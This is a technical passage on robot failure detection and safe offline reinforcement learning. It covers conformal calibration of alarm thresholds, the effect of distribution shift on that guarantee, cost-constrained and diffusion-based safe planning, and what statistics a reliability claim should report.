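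The surgical results also depended on the camera and the kind of failure. The share of failures detected fell from 95.6% to 46.2% when a fixed camera was used instead of the one on the wrist. Huang and colleagues had deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of these, but only 87.8% of those that occurred naturally.

Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. These averages use the best of several scores in each setting, so an operator who has to choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

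False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, an operator would get about 9 correct alarms and 347 false ones at FIPER's rates, compared with about 10 correct and 25 false at the surgical detector's rates. An operator who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore the alarms. FIPER's false-alarm rate might be lower in ordinary use, however, because its tests deliberately included many altered scenes.

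### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from successful runs alone and limits the rate of false alarms. It works as follows:

1. Collect $N$ successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Record the highest score in each run and sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, and set the threshold to the peak at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
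4. Raise an alarm as soon as the score in a new run exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the peaks in nine successful runs are 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2 and 5.8, and the operator accepts a 20% false-alarm rate. The threshold is the peak in position $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, which is 4.2. If a tenth run under the same conditions also succeeds, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds 4.2 only if it is one of the two highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 10. This result doesn't depend on how the detector computes its score or on how the scores are distributed.

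Huang and colleagues used 19 runs and a rate $\alpha$ of 5%, so their threshold was the highest of the 19 peaks. Nineteen is the minimum for that rate, because $\alpha$ must be at least $1/(N+1)$ for $N$ runs. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

The "+1" in the formula matters when there are few runs. With ten runs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the ordinary 90th percentile is the second-highest peak, which a new run exceeds with probability 2/11, or 18%. The corrected threshold is the highest peak, which lowers that probability to 1/11, or 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected version and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

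The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of calibration runs the operator might have collected. With 19 runs and a target of 5%, about one set in seven gives a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 10%.

FIPER's best-scoring threshold has no such guarantee. It sets a separate limit at each time step, so a run has many chances to cross one. If a run had 100 independent steps with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, 99% of successful runs would raise an alarm. Neighbouring steps are far from independent, which helps explain why the measured false-alarm rate was only 35%. Two other thresholds, for which FIPER proves a guarantee, reduced false alarms to 16% and 13%, but the share of failures detected fell from 91% to 72% and 59%.

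Even 13% is above the 1% to 10% that these thresholds were meant to allow. One likely reason is that the tests included successful runs in altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. The method also reused its calibration runs to train the observation score, although the proof requires separate runs.

### Why the guarantee fails when conditions change

The ranking argument requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that changes in the environment, worn hardware and drifting sensors break this assumption in deployment. A new task also breaks it, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that tasks the robot has not seen are unavailable at calibration.

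In the nine-run example, suppose new lighting adds 1.5 to every score without affecting the robot's success. Six of the nine successful runs would then exceed 4.2, so the false-alarm rate would be about 67% instead of 20%. Xu and colleagues saw this on their real robot when they calibrated on normal runs and then started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula, or with a towel of a new colour. Most of their detectors performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating in each new setting helped, but the operator has to know that the setting has changed and collect successful runs there.

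A change can also lower the score and hide a failure. When Huang and colleagues put the needle in an unusual starting position, the fixed-camera detector caught only 3 of 20 failures. They suggest that the detector may lose sensitivity because it compares each view with the preceding ones, which were already abnormal.

Conformal calibration on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies the guarantee at any level. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would also require data from failures. Those data would have to resemble the failures that occur in deployment.

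### Safe actions and recorded actions

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar behaviour would miss any dangerous actions that appear in the training data and flag any safe actions that do not.

Offline safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a separate signal. Each transition in the dataset has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for each time step spent too close to a person. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return whose expected total cost stays below a limit $d$:

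$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d.$$

A common method subtracts $\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d)$ from the expected return, where $C$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit on its expected value. It raises the weight $\lambda$ while the estimated expected cost is above $d$ and lowers it otherwise.

This constraint applies to the average over runs. A policy can meet a limit of 10 with no cost in 95% of runs and a cost of 200 in the rest. The cost estimate also comes from recorded data, so it can be badly wrong about unseen actions, just as a critic can.

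Keeping the policy near the data doesn't solve this problem. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues) calls a dataset "tempting" if the policies that produced it earn more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. Staying close to such data leads to unsafe behaviour. *OASIS* therefore trains a diffusion model on the recordings, generates new trajectories conditioned on low cost and high reward, and trains the policy on those. Its safety analysis assumes that the generated states closely match those the best safe policy would visit, and that the model that fills in the actions is accurate. Learned models also label the costs, and they could label an unsafe synthetic trajectory as safe.

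*Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a benchmark of driving and robot tasks. Some methods that limit average safety violations exceeded the limit even in simple tasks. Imitating only the safe trajectories met the limit in most tasks, but earned less reward than the paper's own planner. FISOR, a diffusion method that aims for no violations, was safer than the methods with average limits, but it was so cautious that it earned lower rewards.

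### Imposing hard limits during denoising

If an engineer can write a danger down as a formula, a planner can enforce the limit directly. *SafeDiffuser* (2023) describes each limit with a function $b(x)$ that is at least zero when the planned state $x$ is allowed. For a wall, $b$ might be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. At each denoising step, the method looks for the smallest change to the network's proposed movement that satisfies a condition such as

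$$\nabla b(x)\cdot u \;\ge\; -\kappa\, b(x),$$

where $u$ is the corrected movement per unit of denoising time and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The closer a state is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach.

For example, let $x$ be the distance from a wall in metres, which must stay at least 2, so $b(x) = x - 2$. At $x = 2.5$ the network outputs $u = -3$, which would soon take the state past the limit. With $\kappa = 1$, the condition requires $u$ to be no lower than $-0.5$, and this bound rises to zero as $x$ approaches 2. A denoising step longer than 1 could still overshoot the limit, so the guarantee requires small steps.

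This method lets engineers add information that the recordings lack. In the earlier example of two roads with a thin wall between them, an engineer who knows about the wall can specify it as a constraint. If the engineer omits the wall or puts it in the wrong place, the guarantee gives no protection.

The guarantee also covers only the plan. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) describes it as invariance of the diffusion process, meaning that once a planned state is within the limits, later denoising steps keep it there. Whether the robot stays within them depends on how well it follows the plan. Limiting individual states also doesn't constrain the movement between them. If planned positions are 50 cm apart, two allowed positions can lie on opposite sides of a wall 20 cm thick.

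### How a constraint can push a plan off the data

Suppose recorded cars pass a parked bicycle with 0.8 to 1.2 metres of clearance, and an engineer requires 1.5. No recording meets this constraint, so it pushes the plan to about 1.5 metres, and no recording shows whether the car would have to leave its lane to pass at that distance.

Even when the data include safe plans, correcting the unsafe ones changes the distribution. If clearance is spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres and the minimum allowed is 1 metre, discarding the unsafe plans leaves an even spread between 1 and 2 metres. Moving each unsafe plan to the nearest allowed value instead puts half of all plans exactly at 1 metre, where any control error that reduces clearance breaks the limit.

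When a plan contains many states, changing one to satisfy a constraint can also make it inconsistent with the others. If planned positions are 0.1 seconds apart and the constraint moves one of them half a metre sideways, the car would need a sideways speed of 5 metres per second to reach it. Later denoising steps may smooth the plan, but the constraint has still moved it away from the trajectories the network learned from.

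Enforcing the limit early can also produce a plan that passes through an obstacle. While the plan is still mostly noise, some of its positions may be to the left of the obstacle and some to the right. The constraint then stops any of them from crossing, so the finished plan may jump from one side to the other even though each position is allowed. *SafeDiffuser* notes that states that satisfy the limit early can get stuck in this way, and proposes relaxed and time-varying versions of the constraint.

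*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the plan at each denoising step with model predictive control, which optimises a sequence of actions using an explicit model of how the robot moves. It improved safety and task success over earlier methods in simulations of a robot arm with fixed and moving obstacles, and was also tested on a real arm. But it needs an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, which many users of offline learning don't have.

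### What a reliability claim should report

Average return is a poor measure of rare failures. A policy that scores 100 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest has the same average as one that always scores 99. A reliability claim should therefore include the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate.

If a policy completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate $p$ is the value at which such a result would have a probability of only 5%:

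$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%.$$

At a failure rate of one in 100, a robot that does 100 tasks a day would fail about once a day. To put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate, engineers need about 30,000 test runs without a failure. Such a limit applies only if the test runs are a fair sample of deployment conditions. If engineers change the policy after a failure, they have to start counting again.

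Seo and Joa's adaptive driving model is far from such limits, with failures in about one in eight simulated scenes.

Evaluators should measure OOD rates on the states the policy reaches in deployment. They should also report how far those states are from the nearest ones in the training data, since a familiar action can be wrong in an unfamiliar state.

Engineers should test policies that use guidance at several guidance strengths, because a result at the best strength doesn't show how far the strength can vary before performance drops. They should choose the strength on one set of runs and measure failures on another.

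Finally, a claim that relies on a monitor should describe what happens after an alarm. Lee and colleagues' robots hand over to an expert, whereas Huang and colleagues leave recovery to future work. Stopping is often reasonable for a robot arm, but a walking robot may fall and a car may block a motorway. The report should state how long the fallback takes and how often it works. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs, the monitor catches 87.8% of failures, as Huang and colleagues found for natural ones, and the fallback rescues 90% of those it catches. The remaining failure rate is

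$$1\% \times (1 - 0.878 \times 0.9) \approx 0.21\%,$$

or about one run in 480.
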